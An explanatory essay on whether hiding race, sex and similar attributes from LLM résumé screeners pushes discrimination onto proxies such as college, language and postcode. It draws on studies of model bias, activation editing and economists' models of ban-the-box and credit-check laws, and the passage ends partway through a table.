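# Can refusing to use sensitive attributes make aligned models discriminate through proxies?

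## Sensitive attributes, proxies and the ways of hiding information

Employers increasingly use large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to read job applications and recommend whom to interview. The people who build and deploy these models usually try to keep race, sex and similar characteristics out of the recommendations. A model can still treat groups differently by reacting to details that correlate with race or sex, which is called proxy discrimination. In June 2026, a federal judge in California ruled that the software company Workday must face class-action claims that its screening algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers (Gao, Jiang and Yan, *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, 2026).

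Suppose an employer deletes the name from an applicant's résumé for a data analyst job in Washington, DC. The résumé still lists a degree from Howard University (which is historically Black), fluency in Haitian Creole, a postcode in a mostly Black neighbourhood, and six years of work as an analyst.

The applicant's race is a sensitive attribute, a characteristic the decision is not supposed to depend on. Sex and disability are others, and some laws protect more. *New York City Human Rights Law* (New York City Commission on Human Rights, 2022) includes arrest or conviction record and credit history in its list of protected characteristics.

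The college, the language and the postcode are proxies, meaning features that correlate with a sensitive attribute and can stand in for it. California's rules on automated employment decisions define "proxy" in nearly the same way, according to the California Civil Rights Department's *Civil Rights Council Secures Approval for Regulations to Protect Against Employment Discrimination* (2025), which lists it among the defined terms, and DCI Consulting's *CA FEHA Amendments Cheat Sheet* (2026), which gives the wording. The definition covers any characteristic "closely correlated with a basis protected by the Act". A postcode alone may reveal little, but a postcode, a college and a language together may reveal a good deal. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues therefore measure the strength of proxies jointly in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025). They train a classifier to predict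 the sensitive attribute from all the remaining features and record how well it separates the groups, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The six years of experience are a job-relevant signal, meaning information that predicts job performance. A feature can be both a proxy and a job-relevant signal. A degree from Howard correlates with race and also certifies training, so a model that gives weight to the degree is not necessarily discriminating. Much of the dispute over proxies is about how much of that weight to attribute to race and how much to training.

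Researchers usually measure the outcome as a callback gap, the difference between two groups' rates of being invited to the next hiring stage with equal qualifications. Gao and colleagues compute it from pairs of profiles that differ only in the name:

$$\Delta_{\text{race}} = \left[P(\text{yes} \mid \text{White}) - P(\text{yes} \mid \text{Black})\right] \times 100$$

A value of +2 means that White-sounding names get a yes two percentage points more often than Black-sounding names, and a negative value means that Black-sounding names get a yes more often.

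A gap between groups can arise without any dislike of a group. An employer who cannot tell from a résumé how reliable an applicant is, but believes that average reliability differs between groups, may judge the applicant by the group's average. Economists call this statistical discrimination, and it depends on missing or noisy information about the individual. US law distinguishes disparate treatment, which is deciding by the protected attribute itself, from disparate impact, which is using a neutral rule (such as a preference for certain postcodes) that burdens one group more without sufficient justification.

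### Four forms of suppression

Suppression here means any measure meant to keep a sensitive attribute out of a model's decision. It takes four main forms in a language model, which differ greatly in what information the model can still use.

Redaction deletes the attribute from the text before the model reads it, as the employer did with the applicant's name, and leaves everything else. Tan, Khoo and colleagues note in *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) that conventional anonymisation typically leaves spoken languages, co-curricular activities, volunteering and hobbies on a résumé. An employer could delete more, but the work gets harder. Software can strip out a name or a declared language by rule because each sits in its own field. Clues in running prose have no such field, as Chen and Xiao point out in *Beyond the Name* (2026), so removing them means cutting whole passages, along with any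 job-relevant information in them.

Computer scientists call the general strategy of leaving out sensitive attributes "fairness through unawareness". Ceccon and colleagues call it ineffective because the remaining features also encode the attribute. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics*, distinguish this deliberate omission from cases where demographic data are missing or legally inaccessible. An employer that redacts names may still have them on file and can compare callbacks by group afterwards, but an employer that never collected the data has to estimate group membership from proxies such as geography.

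Instructed blindness leaves the attribute in the text and tells the model to ignore it. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) tested three versions: an instruction not to discriminate, an instruction to ignore race and gender, and a request to estimate the decision the model would have made without knowing them. In the example, the name, college, language and postcode would remain in the model's input, and the model would have to cancel out whatever effect the name has on its answer. People are bad at this, and nobody can check what a given person would have decided without knowing the attribute. A researcher can easily check a model by putting the same question to a fresh copy with the attribute removed. Christian and Mazor also gave models a tool for querying such a copy themselves. When the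 copy receives only the cleaned text, this is redaction performed by the model.

Alignment training comes earlier than either, changing the model before any résumé arrives. It follows pre-training and fits the model to human norms and preferences. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is one public statement of a developer's aims. Under its fairness rule, the assistant should not show preference based on demographic details or protected traits unless the law or the context requires it. For example, if two students, Mike and Maria, submit the same proof of the Pythagorean theorem, the assistant should give both the same score. Under the same rule, the assistant should answer factual questions about group differences, such as average SAT scores by ethnicity, so the rule restricts the use of race in decisions, not knowledge about race.

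After such training, the name and all the proxies remain in the text, and the model still has the concept of race. The training should change only how that concept affects the output, but it can apparently also alter whether the model registers race at all, at least in ambiguous text. In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) compared Meta's Llama 3 models before and after alignment training on prompts where "black" and "white" could mean races or colours. The aligned model mostly represented the words internally as colours, while the base model kept both meanings.

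The last form, editing internal activations, works inside the model while it runs. At each layer of its network a language model turns every word or word fragment into a long list of numbers, its activations, and researchers have found that a concept such as race often corresponds to a direction in the space of these numbers. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, find that direction and neutralise it:

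1. They run the model on texts associated with White people and on matching texts associated with Black people, and average the activations for each set.
2. They subtract one average from the other, scale the result by how much each number normally varies, and shrink it to length one. This gives the race direction $u$.
3. They compute $b$, the midpoint between the two groups' positions along $u$.
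4. When the model later reads a résumé, they replace each activation $v$ with $v' = v - (\langle v, u\rangle - b)\,u$, where $\langle v, u\rangle$ is the position of $v$ along $u$.

The last step moves every activation to the neutral midpoint along the race direction and leaves its other components unchanged. Karvonen and Marks apply it to every word fragment at every layer, and do the same for gender. The model still has all the text, including the name. The edit can also remove racial information that the model infers from a college, if that information lies along the same direction. In their tests, an edit built from an unrelated synthetic dataset narrowed the gap between candidates affiliated with historically Black colleges and those affiliated with mostly White ones. The edit would not remove a college's influence on the decision through other routes, such as a stored association between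 its name and low prestige.

### What the laws hide and what a guardrail hides

The suspicion that hiding information can backfire comes largely from economists' work on two kinds of law. Ban-the-box laws stop employers from asking about a criminal record early in hiring. New York City's version postpones the question until a provisional job offer, according to the online guide *NYC Human Rights Law*. Credit-check laws restrict the use of applicants' credit histories. Both hide a fact about the applicant but leave race visible, often through the name. An employer who wants to avoid people with criminal records but cannot ask about them may use race to guess who has one. This is statistical discrimination, and it would hurt applicants who have clean records but belong to a group the employer associates with crime.

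A fairness guardrail on a language model usually hides race but leaves facts about the individual visible. If the model uses a substitute for race, it will be something correlated with race, such as the person's college, language or postcode.

| Measure | What it hides | What stays visible | What may replace it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban-the-box law | Criminal record | Name and other signs of race | Race |
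| Credit-check law | Credit history | Name and other signs of race | Race |
| Race guardrail on a model | Race | College, language, postcode | Those correlates of race |
| Criminal-history guardrail on a model | Criminal record | Name and other signs of race | Race |

The reversal matters because many employers want to know about criminal records, so they have a motive to find a substitute when they lose that information. Race, by contrast, is not supposed to be relevant to the job. A model that cannot use race will substitute proxies for it only if race was already affecting its decisions, for instance because past hiring decisions in its training data tracked race. So even solid findings on ban-the-box cannot simply be applied to race guardrails. The harm also differs legally, since an employer who falls back on race commits disparate treatment, while a model that relies on postcodes looks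 more like a case of disparate impact.

A guardrail against using criminal history would match ban-the-box laws exactly. If a developer deletes convictions from applications, or trains a model to disregard them, but leaves the names in place, the model is in the same position as an employer under such a law. It can't use a fact about the individual, but it can still infer race. Most current models have also had some training against using race, but the comparison still holds because the employers in the economists' studies were also legally barred from racial discrimination. If the employer also redacts names, race is harder to infer, and college and postcode become the likelier substitutes.

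### Three claims about proxy bias

People who warn that blindness to sensitive attributes does not work may mean that it leaves proxy bias in place, increases that bias, or changes which group is favored. These claims need different evidence.

Survival, the most modest of them, is leftover proxy bias, an effect of a proxy that exists with or without suppression. Tan and colleagues found evidence that bias can remain after redaction. They wrote 100 résumés without names, made 4,000 variants by adding languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies typical of four ethnic groups and two sexes in Singapore, and gave them to 18 models. Résumés with Chinese and Caucasian markers tended to do best and those with Malay and Indian markers worst, and the gap between the best- and worst-placed groups averaged about 6 to 7 percentage points. The markers were deliberately stereotyped, so this gap shows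 how vulnerable the models are to strong cues and does not estimate real-world discrimination.

A proxy can also survive redaction without affecting a model's decisions. Chen and Xiao gave every résumé the same language line and varied only the prose about community activities and interests. Models still identified the intended background about three-quarters of the time, but their suitability scores for minority and Anglo candidates differed by less than 0.13 points out of 100. Most of the models also shortlisted every candidate, which left little room for a gap to appear. Still, the result shows that when a model can infer an attribute, this does not prove that it uses it.

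The claim that suppression increases proxy bias is stronger, and testing it requires a comparison. Let $e_0$ be the drop in callback rate from swapping one college for another while race is available to the model, and $e_1$ the drop from the same swap under suppression. Displacement is the increase in the proxy's effect caused by suppression, $e_1 - e_0$. If the swap lowers the callback rate by three points in both conditions, the model has a leftover proxy bias of three points and no displacement. If the drop grows from three points to five under suppression, two of the five are displacement. Tan and colleagues' résumés never carried names, so their experiment measures something like $e_1$ but not $e_0$ and cannot show whether redaction increased the bias.

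Sun and colleagues compared Llama 3 70B before and after alignment. In word-association tasks, the base model linked "black" rather than "white" with negative words, guilt or weapons 64.1% of the time, and the aligned model did so 91.4% of the time. When asked outright whether they agreed with such links, the base model showed bias in 49.6% of cases and the aligned model in 8.13%. This is the most direct evidence so far that alignment can reduce open bias while increasing hidden bias. It does not show that alignment shifts discrimination onto proxies in hiring, because the task involved no applicants, "black" is itself a racial term rather than a correlate of race such as a college, and alignment training changes much more than how a model handles race. When names that signal race replaced the colour words, the aligned model's rate of biased associations dropped to 38.5%, below the 50% that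 random pairing would give.

Some evidence suggests that bias can also reverse direction. Gao and colleagues found that GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured White-sounding names by 2.12 points, while each of the 13 later models they tested showed either no significant gap or one of up to 3.01 points in favour of Black-sounding names. They suspect alignment training caused the change. But they compared different models, and the names were always visible, so their results bear on how models use race itself rather than proxies. Christian and Mazor found a reversal within a single model. In a scholarship scenario, GPT-4.1 leaned towards male applicants, but when asked to estimate its decision without knowing race or gender, it leaned against them by a wider margin. These reversals occurred in only some scenarios, and across all of them the instructions mostly reduced the gaps between groups.

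For the applicant from Howard, the direction of a gap matters as well as its size. When Karvonen and Marks added college affiliations to anonymised résumés, the models that showed a gap favoured candidates linked to Howard and Morehouse, which are both historically Black, over those linked to Georgetown and Emory. An audit that reports only the size of a gap would not show a change from three points against candidates linked to Howard and Morehouse to three points in their favour.

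## Four views of what hiding an attribute does

Researchers draw different lessons from such results because they disagree about what hiding an attribute does to a decision. Some think it moves discrimination elsewhere, while others think it prevents discrimination if done thoroughly. A third group argues that a fair decision has to take the attribute into account. A fourth thinks the larger problem is that current models respond openly to race, sex and disability.

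### Hiding information displaces discrimination

In *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Statistical Discrimination*, Agan and Starr (2016) begin with the case for ban-the-box laws. By one estimate they cite, 25% of Black Americans have a felony conviction, compared with 6% of other Americans. A conviction makes it much harder to get a job, so a law that helps people with convictions find work should help Black men most. They object that employers who can't see records may use race to guess who has a conviction, which would hurt Black applicants with clean records.

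Ban-the-box laws only delay the question about criminal records, but Agan and Starr argue that employers still have a reason to guess the answer early. Interviews and provisional offers are costly, and employers may not want to spend money on someone who will fail the background check. Statistical discrimination requires only that the missing information be costly to get. It is illegal, but the law against it is hard to enforce. In a research brief based on their paper, Agan and Starr call ban-the-box alone "counterproductive" for reducing racial disparity. They suggest combining it with better enforcement or with tax credits for hiring people with records.

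Removing information can also do harm when employers make no guesses about race. Bartik and Nelson (2025), in *Deleting a Signal*, argue that it hurts the groups for which the information was most precise relative to the remaining signals. They estimate that employers learn less from interviews about Black applicants than about White ones. If so, a ban on credit checks can take away some of the best evidence that good Black applicants have, even if the employer believes that the two groups are equally good on average. Clifford and Shoag, in *No More Credit Score*, call the shift to other signals "signal substitution" and conclude that it may hurt minority applicants. However, *Testing Common Causality of Covariates* (2026), an econometrics paper, describes the literature on ban-the-box's labour-market effects as mixed.

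Sun and colleagues give a similar warning about language models, but for a different reason. They hypothesise that an aligned model's safeguards against biased answers activate only when the model detects that race is involved. Training that makes the model less likely to detect race would then disable the safeguards and leave the biased associations in place. In support, they found that pushing a model to represent "black" and "white" as races made its word associations less biased. They see this problem as one case of a broader failure, in which suppressing a sensitive concept makes a model worse at detecting bias. Their account doesn't require the model to substitute anything for race, so it supports a general warning about blindness more than a prediction that models will give more weight to colleges or postcodes.

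### Blinding works if it is real

Christian and Mazor appeal to the image of blindfolded Justice and to the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", a thought experiment in which people choose fair arrangements without knowing their own ethnicity, sex or talents. In the cases they study, the fair decision is the one the decision-maker would have made without knowing the biasing fact. Research on hindsight bias shows that people who know a fact misjudge what they would have thought without it, even when they have an incentive to be accurate. Such people can only estimate their bias and correct for it, and they may overcorrect.

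On this account, an instruction to ignore race fails because it asks a model for the same pretence of not knowing. A fresh copy that never receives the applicant's race doesn't have to pretend, and the deleted words cannot affect its answer. The copy also provides a stricter standard than the callback gap. An instruction might equalise average callbacks while making many individual decisions worse, so Christian and Mazor measure how far each answer is from the blinded copy's. If a model queries its blinded copy and then overrides the answer, an auditor can see the override.

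Karvonen and Marks also distinguish between telling a model not to use demographic information and removing the model's ability to represent it. Employers' prompts vary in job, company and wording, and an anti-bias instruction that works in one prompt may fail in another. Karvonen and Marks expect an internal edit to be more reliable because a model tends to represent race in much the same way across prompts. They don't try to erase everything the model knows about race or sex. The model may still link nurses with caregiving, for instance, as long as that link doesn't affect who gets an interview.

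The guarantee covers only what someone deletes. Christian and Mazor removed stated race, stated sex and gendered pronouns from short scenarios, which is much easier than removing every trace of race from a résumé. A supporter of blinding can accept this and still expect partial blinding to help somewhat. *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (2026), a study of redacting case reports before prosecutors decide on charges, gives some support to that expectation. Redaction removed much of the racial signal, although a prosecutor could still make a weak guess about race from basic facts.

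### Fair decisions need the attribute

In *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011), Dwork, Hardt and colleagues began a tradition that rejects blindness to sensitive attributes as a route to fairness. They argue that a decision-maker can replace an explicit test for group membership with a practically equivalent one. For example, deleting the sex and sexual interest fields from a gay man's Facebook data would almost surely not hide his sexuality, because an informal study had found that the preferences of a man's male friends help predict his own. Such proxies can have a discriminatory effect even if nobody knows they exist.

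They propose instead that a decision-maker treat similar people similarly. Someone, ideally a regulator or a civil rights organisation, sets a public measure $d(x,y)$ of how much two people differ for the task at hand, on a scale from 0 to 1. A classifier $M$ assigns each person a probability of each outcome, and it is fair if every pair of people satisfies

$$D(M(x), M(y)) \le d(x,y)$$

where $D$ is the distance between the two sets of probabilities. If two applicants differ by 0.05, their chances of an interview may differ by at most five percentage points. Within that limit, the employer can pursue its own goals.

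The "awareness" in the title refers to this measure, and whoever constructs it can take race into account. The same test score may mean different things for people who had different opportunities, and some admissions offices add points to the scores of disadvantaged students. Dwork and colleagues expect comparisons between groups to require human judgment, and they concede that obtaining the measure is among the hardest parts of their proposal. They also describe "fair affirmative action", which gives each group a share of the outcomes equal to its share of the population while treating similar individuals as similarly as possible.

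Lipton, McAuley and Chouldechova later made a more direct case for using the attribute. According to the survey *Fairness in Information Access Systems* (2021), they argue that openly treating groups differently reduces disparate impact more effectively than indirect methods do and is easier to reason about.

Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, extend the criticism of blindness to language models. In 32 of the 37 fairness benchmarks they reviewed, the ideal was to treat groups identically. But US employers must reasonably accommodate religious practice, so a shop that bans headwear might be able to forbid an employee to wear a baseball cap but not a hijab. A model that ignores religion cannot tell the two cases apart. Wang, Phan and colleagues want models to distinguish between groups only where the context calls for it, and they warn that existing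 debiasing methods can make models worse at this.

### Models use the attribute openly

Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, and Gao and colleagues point out that many current models respond directly to an applicant's race or sex when a profile states it or signals it through a name. These responses often favour women and Black candidates, while a stated disability lowers a candidate's chances on average. An auditor who looks only for subtle proxies could miss these effects.

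Wang, Shen and Thaler see a danger here even though some historically disadvantaged groups benefit. Discrimination by human employers is concentrated in a minority of firms, so regulators can in principle tackle it firm by firm. Models from different developers have similar tendencies, so their widespread use could repeat the same pattern across the labour market. It could also create new inequalities between disadvantaged groups, which current regulation is not designed to detect. Gao and colleagues object on principle that a screener favouring either side does not treat applicants equally. They are more hopeful about the trend, because the newest OpenAI model they tested showed no significant gap by race or sex. They suggest alignment methods may have matured, in which case the problem could be temporary.

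### Which views are compatible

Displacement under ban-the-box does not count against Christian and Mazor's method, because their method removes race itself from what the blinded copy sees. Blinding also suits cases where a model uses race openly. If a model favours Black-sounding names, deleting the names removes that preference, unless other clues to race replace them. Even then, displacement need not hurt Black applicants. A model that favours them might put more weight on a Howard degree once the name is gone, which would benefit applicants from Howard.

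Blindness and awareness conflict less than they seem to, because an employer can withhold a sensitive attribute from the model and still give it to the auditor. Dwork and colleagues note that their standard can be used to check a classifier with data that the classifier never receives. Christian and Mazor accept that awareness is sometimes fairer than blindness.

The findings about models' internals are harder to reconcile. Sun and colleagues reduced bias by making race more prominent in a model's activations, while Karvonen and Marks reduced it by neutralising race in them. Both results can be correct, since one concerns word associations and the other hiring decisions, but they suggest opposite approaches for developers. Gao and colleagues' principle of equal treatment also conflicts with deliberate correction. But supporters of correction need not approve of current models' preferences.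 Nobody has publicly justified the size of these preferences, and Karvonen and Marks found that they change with the wording of the prompt.

### Five questions that divide the views

The table gives each view's prediction on the five main points of dispute. No author addresses all five, so some entries extend an argument beyond what its proponents wrote.

| Question | Displacement | Real blinding | Awareness | Open use |
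|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does a guess from group membership replace a hidden fact? | Yes, if the fact matters and the group is visible | Only if the model can still tell the group | Often, so someone should correct for it | Yes, at least when work experience is missing |
| Does hiding the group label help on balance? | Doubtful, because other signals or unchecked associations remain | Yes, and more so as the hiding becomes more complete | Rarely, and it makes correction harder | Yes, because it removes the largest effect |
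| Can a model be blind? | It can fail to register race and still give biased answers | Yes, through a fresh copy or an internal edit | Not when the data are rich | Blind enough, once the stated attribute is gone |
| What does alignment training change? | The model notices race less often | Behaviour in simple tests, but not reliably in realistic ones | It may encourage equal treatment where differences matter | The model gives stated attributes more weight |
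| May a decision-maker use the attribute for correction? | Sun and colleagues favour more awareness of race, while the economists focus on information and incentives | Yes for audits, and sometimes for decisions | Yes, under a public standard | Not to favour a race or sex, though disability may need accommodation |

Wang, Shen and Thaler, who emphasise open use, provide some evidence for guessing. They found that models imposed extra penalties on women, Black candidates and disabled candidates when work experience was missing. This resembles the behaviour the economists fear from employers. In Bartik and Nelson's argument, by contrast, the harm depends on how precise the remaining signals are for each group rather than on what the employer believes about group averages.

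Displacement can occur even where hiding the label helps on balance. Suppose an applicant's name lowers the callback rate by three percentage points and the applicant's college lowers it by one. If deleting the name raises the college penalty to two points, one point of discrimination has moved to the college, but the total penalty has fallen from four points to two. Evidence of displacement therefore counts against blinding only if proxy effects grow by at least as much as the effect that blinding removed.

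A model's blindness to an attribute depends on what it can infer and what it does with the inference. Tan and colleagues found that models could infer ethnicity from anonymised résumés using language markers alone. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) reports that gender could still be recovered from German résumés written by language models, even after anonymisation and gender-neutral rewording. These findings support the awareness view's claim that blindness is rarely complete. Whether the inferred attribute changes decisions is a separate question, and Chen and Xiao warn that audits testing for this can overlook distortions the test itself produces.

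The disagreement about alignment training is partly about whether models lack the ability to recognise when group differences matter or fail to use it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, argue that models often have this ability but fall back on equal treatment because it is an easier rule. Models usually gave better answers when asked whether the differences mattered before being asked for a decision. If they are right, better prompts may fix some failures that seem to require retraining. Their account is compatible with Wang, Shen and Thaler's finding, because a model may endorse equal treatment when asked about groups and still favour one group when it scores individual applicants.

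Experiments can show whether using race or sex to correct decisions narrows a gap, but not whether the law allows an employer to do it. In US law, deciding by race is disparate treatment no matter which group benefits. Wang, Shen and Thaler point out that disability is different because the Americans with Disabilities Act emphasises reasonable accommodation, not just identical treatment. An employer that hides a disability from its screening model may also hide the reason an applicant needs an accommodation.

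## How removing one piece of information shifts weight to others

The economists' warning about hidden information rests on a theory of how employers judge people they know little about. Edmund Phelps proposed a simple version in 1972. An employer wants to know an applicant's ability, $q$, but sees only a score, $y$, such as a test result, which equals ability plus random error. Aigner and Cain (1977), in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, write the employer's best estimate as

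$$E(q \mid y) = (1-\gamma)\,\alpha + \gamma\, y$$

Here $\alpha$ is the average ability of the applicant's group, and $\gamma$ is the reliability of the score, the share of variation in scores that comes from ability rather than error. The employer ignores the group average when the score is perfectly reliable ($\gamma = 1$) and relies on it entirely when the score is worthless ($\gamma = 0$). Removing a good source of information makes what remains less reliable, so the employer gives the group average more weight.

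Group membership can matter in this formula even if two groups have the same average ability. Suppose both groups average 50, but the score has a reliability of 0.8 for one and 0.5 for the other. An applicant who scores 70 gets an estimate of 66 in the group with more reliable scores and 60 in the other. For an applicant who scores 30, the estimates are 34 and 40. Less reliable scores therefore lower the estimates for strong applicants and raise them for weak ones. There is some evidence that reliability differs between groups. Aigner and Cain cite a review which found that the SAT predicted college grades less well for Black students than for White ones. Escudé, Onuchic and colleagues (2026), in *Misperception and Informativeness in Statistical Discrimination*, cite a similar finding for poorer students compared with richer ones.

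Aigner and Cain denied that unequal reliability alone amounts to economic discrimination. If employers pay everyone their expected ability, two equally able groups earn the same on average. Onuchic (2022), in *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination*, explains that this holds for any pay rule that is linear in expected ability. Hiring isn't linear, because an applicant either gets an interview or doesn't. A small difference between two groups' estimates can therefore produce a large difference in callbacks, or none at all, depending on where the employer sets the cutoff.

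In Kenneth Arrow's version of the theory, from the early 1970s, beliefs about a group can be self-fulfilling. Borjas and Goldberg, in *Biased Screening and Discrimination in the Labor Market*, identify its ingredients as costly screening and different prior expectations about each group's productivity. Onuchic illustrates the idea with a 1993 model by Coate and Loury, in which workers choose whether to pay for a skill that employers can observe only imperfectly. If employers expect few members of a group to have the skill, they discount good results from that group. Acquiring the skill then pays less, so fewer members acquire it, which confirms the expectation. The two groups may have been identical at the start, so the average that an employer relies on can itself result from discrimination.

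### When the employer has a cut-off

Much can depend on the employer, as an invented example shows. Suppose that 15% of White applicants and 35% of Black applicants have a criminal record. The employer cares only about criminal records and hires anyone whose chance of having one is at most 25%.

If the employer can see records, it hires everyone without one, which is 85 of every 100 White applicants and 65 of every 100 Black applicants. If the law hides records but the employer can still see race, it estimates that each White applicant has a 15% chance of having a record and each Black applicant a 35% chance. The employer now hires all the White applicants and none of the Black ones. For every 100 applicants of each race, 65 Black applicants without records lose jobs they would have gotten, and 15 White applicants with records are hired.

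A different cut-off changes the result completely:

| What the employer sees and accepts | White applicants hired (of 100) | Black applicants hired (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Records visible, any of the cut-offs below | 85 | 65 |
| Records hidden, cut-off at 10% | 0 | 0 |
| Records hidden, cut-off at 25% | 100 | 0 |
| Records hidden, cut-off at 40% | 100 | 100 |

With a cut-off at 40%, hiding records closes the racial gap and helps everyone who has a record. Only employers whose cut-offs lie between 15% and 35% produce the harm that Agan and Starr feared, so a law's effect on average callbacks depends on how many such employers there are. If cut-offs were spread evenly from 0 to 100%, 85% of employers would accept White applicants and 65% would accept Black applicants once records were hidden. Those are the same overall rates as before, but applicants with clean records would now be rejected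 as often as applicants of the same race with convictions.

Hiding names as well makes the outcome depend on the racial mix of the applicants. If half the applicants are Black, the average chance of a record is 25%, and the employer with the 25% cut-off hires everybody. If 60% are Black, the average rises to 27% and the employer hires nobody.

Unlike the employer in this example, real employers may not know the true rates. Escudé and colleagues cite evidence that some misjudge racial differences in criminal convictions. Suppose that only 20% of Black applicants have a record but the employer believes the figure is 35%. With the 25% cut-off, this employer hires 80 of 100 Black applicants when it can see records and none when it can't. If it knew the true rate, it would hire all 100 without seeing records. Information about individuals corrects for mistaken beliefs about their group, so withholding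 it hurts a group that employers underrate. Escudé and colleagues prove a version of this for average pay, and show that the reverse can hold for a group that employers overrate.

Aigner and Cain doubted that such mistakes could last, because competitors with better judgment would take over the market. But employers learn little about people they never hire. Onuchic describes a model by Bardhi, Guo and Strulovici in which an employer first tries the slightly favoured of two almost identical workers. In jobs where most news is bad news, such as flying an airliner, the favoured worker stays until something goes wrong, and the employer may never find out how good the other worker is.

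Patty and Penn (2022), in *Ban The Box?*, present a fuller model of ban-the-box, in which applicants also decide whether to become qualified. Becoming qualified is feasible for only some people, and Patty and Penn call the share of such people in a group its "potential". They assume that people with criminal records have lower potential because they have had fewer chances to learn job skills. A test gives the employer a clear pass, a clear fail or an unclear result. The employer hires after a clear pass, rejects after a clear fail, and hires after an unclear result only if the group's potential is high enough. If the test detects qualified and unqualified people equally well, the potential required is the wage divided by what a qualified worker is worth to the employer.

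An employer who sees records applies this threshold separately to people with and without them, while one who doesn't has to apply it to the average potential of the whole pool. Suppose the test is accurate enough that everyone who is able to qualify does so whether or not the employer sees records, and that only the group without records meets the threshold. If the pool's average also meets it, hiding records helps people who have them and doesn't hurt other applicants. If the average falls short, hiding records hurts people without them and helps no applicant. The employer loses in both cases because it has to treat two different groups alike.

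Patty and Penn suggest accounting for race by running the analysis separately for each racial group. With the record rates from the invented example, and a potential of 0.6 for people without records and 0.3 for people with them, the average potential is 0.555 among White applicants and 0.495 among Black applicants. If the threshold is 0.5, the employer hires White applicants with unclear results and rejects Black applicants with the same results, although the two averages differ by only 0.06.

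Hiding records can also change how many people qualify. Patty and Penn argue that for many entry-level jobs, employers can spot an unqualified applicant more easily than they can confirm a qualified one. People with visible records then have little reason to acquire skills, since an unclear result won't get them hired. Hiding records gives them a reason when the pool's average potential is high, and the employer also gains if enough of them can qualify. When the average is low, hiding records removes the incentive for people without records too, and both workers and employers end up worse off.

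### When the remaining signals are noisier for one group

The cut-off example works only if the groups' criminal records differ, but Bartik and Nelson's argument about credit checks holds even when the groups have the same averages, as another invented example can show.

Ability has the same mean and a variance of 1 in both groups. The employer sees a credit report and an interview, each of which equals ability plus random noise. The noise in the credit report has a variance of 1 for everyone. The noise in the interview has a variance of 1 for White applicants and 4 for Black applicants, perhaps because interviewers find it harder to read people from a different background. The employer hires applicants whose expected ability exceeds the mean by at least 1.

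A sensible employer weights each signal by its precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of its noise. If $c$ and $i$ are the credit and interview scores, measured from the mean, and $p_c$ and $p_i$ are their precisions, expected ability above the mean is

$$\frac{p_c\,c + p_i\,i}{1 + p_c + p_i}$$

The 1 in the denominator is the precision of what the employer knows before seeing any signal. Deleting the credit report removes $p_c$ from the numerator and the denominator, so the weight on the interview rises. The employer's estimates also cluster more closely around the mean, and fewer applicants meet the hiring threshold.

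| | White applicants | Black applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on the credit report | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| Weight on the interview, with a credit report | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| Weight on the interview, without one | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Share hired, with a credit report | 11.0% | 9.0% |
| Share hired, without one | 7.9% | 1.3% |

The share of applicants hired depends on the variance of the employer's estimates, which is $P/(1+P)$, where $P$ is the total precision of the signals. For Black applicants without credit reports, $P$ is 0.25 and the variance is 0.2, so an applicant's estimate has to be 2.24 standard deviations above the mean for the applicant to be worth hiring, and only 1.3% meet that threshold. Without a credit report, a White applicant needs an interview score 2 points above the mean, and a Black applicant needs one 5 points above it. Removing credit reports widens the gap in hiring rates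 from 2.0 percentage points to 6.6.

The example exaggerates the difference in noise. It doubles the standard deviation for Black applicants, but Bartik and Nelson estimate that the standard deviation is about 60% higher. With their estimate and everything else unchanged, the share of Black applicants hired would fall from 9.5% to 3.0%. Removing a signal should also matter less where good substitutes exist. Consistent with this, *The Unintended Consequences of Employer Credit Check Bans for Labor Markets* (2022) reports that vacancies fell less after the bans in occupations where other signals were commonly available.

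The direction of the effect depends on how selective the employer is. If the employer rejects only applicants it expects to be more than 1 point below the mean, deleting the credit report raises the share hired from 89.0% to 92.1% among White applicants and from 91.0% to 98.7% among Black applicants, because the employer can no longer identify the weakest ones. Aigner and Cain described an extreme version of the selective case in 1977. If scores reveal ability perfectly for White applicants and not at all for Black applicants, an employer who wants only people of above-average ability hires half the White applicants and no Black applicants. They thought this model suited college admissions better than the labour market, but a company that picks ten people to interview from hundreds of résumés selects in a similar way.

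The example also assumes that the employer weighs the same interview result differently depending on the applicant's race. An employer who applied the White applicants' weights to everyone would hire 15.9% of Black applicants if it saw credit reports and 18.6% if it didn't, because noisier scores reach the high cut-off more often. Many of those hires would turn out less able than the employer expected, which would give it a reason to change the weights for Black applicants, but it could do that only if it knew, or could guess, which applicants were Black. Bartik and Nelson's mechanism therefore applies better to bans that hide credit or criminal records than to guardrails that hide race.

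### When someone refits a formula without the attribute

A race guardrail resembles a problem that statisticians call omitted-variable bias. In a third invented example, an employer has a formula fitted to its past decisions, which scores each applicant as

$$2x - 3a$$

Here $x$ measures job experience, and $a$ is 1 for members of a disfavoured group and 0 for everyone else. Members unjustifiably lose 3 points. The employer also knows whether each applicant lives in a certain neighbourhood ($z = 1$) or elsewhere ($z = 0$). Half of the applicants live there, and 70% of them belong to the group, compared with 10% of applicants who live elsewhere. Experience is unrelated to group or neighbourhood. While the formula contains $a$, the neighbourhood gets no weight because it adds no information beyond $x$ and $a$.

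Now the employer deletes $a$ and fits a new formula to the same past scores. Residents of the neighbourhood lost 2.1 points on average in the old scores (70% of 3), and people elsewhere lost 0.3. The best-fitting formula reproduces those averages:

$$2x - 0.3 - 1.8z$$

The new coefficient on the neighbourhood is −1.8, which is the old coefficient on the group (−3) times the difference in the rate of group membership between the two areas (0.7 − 0.1).

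| Applicant | Share of applicants | Penalty with the attribute | Penalty after refitting |
|---|---|---|---|
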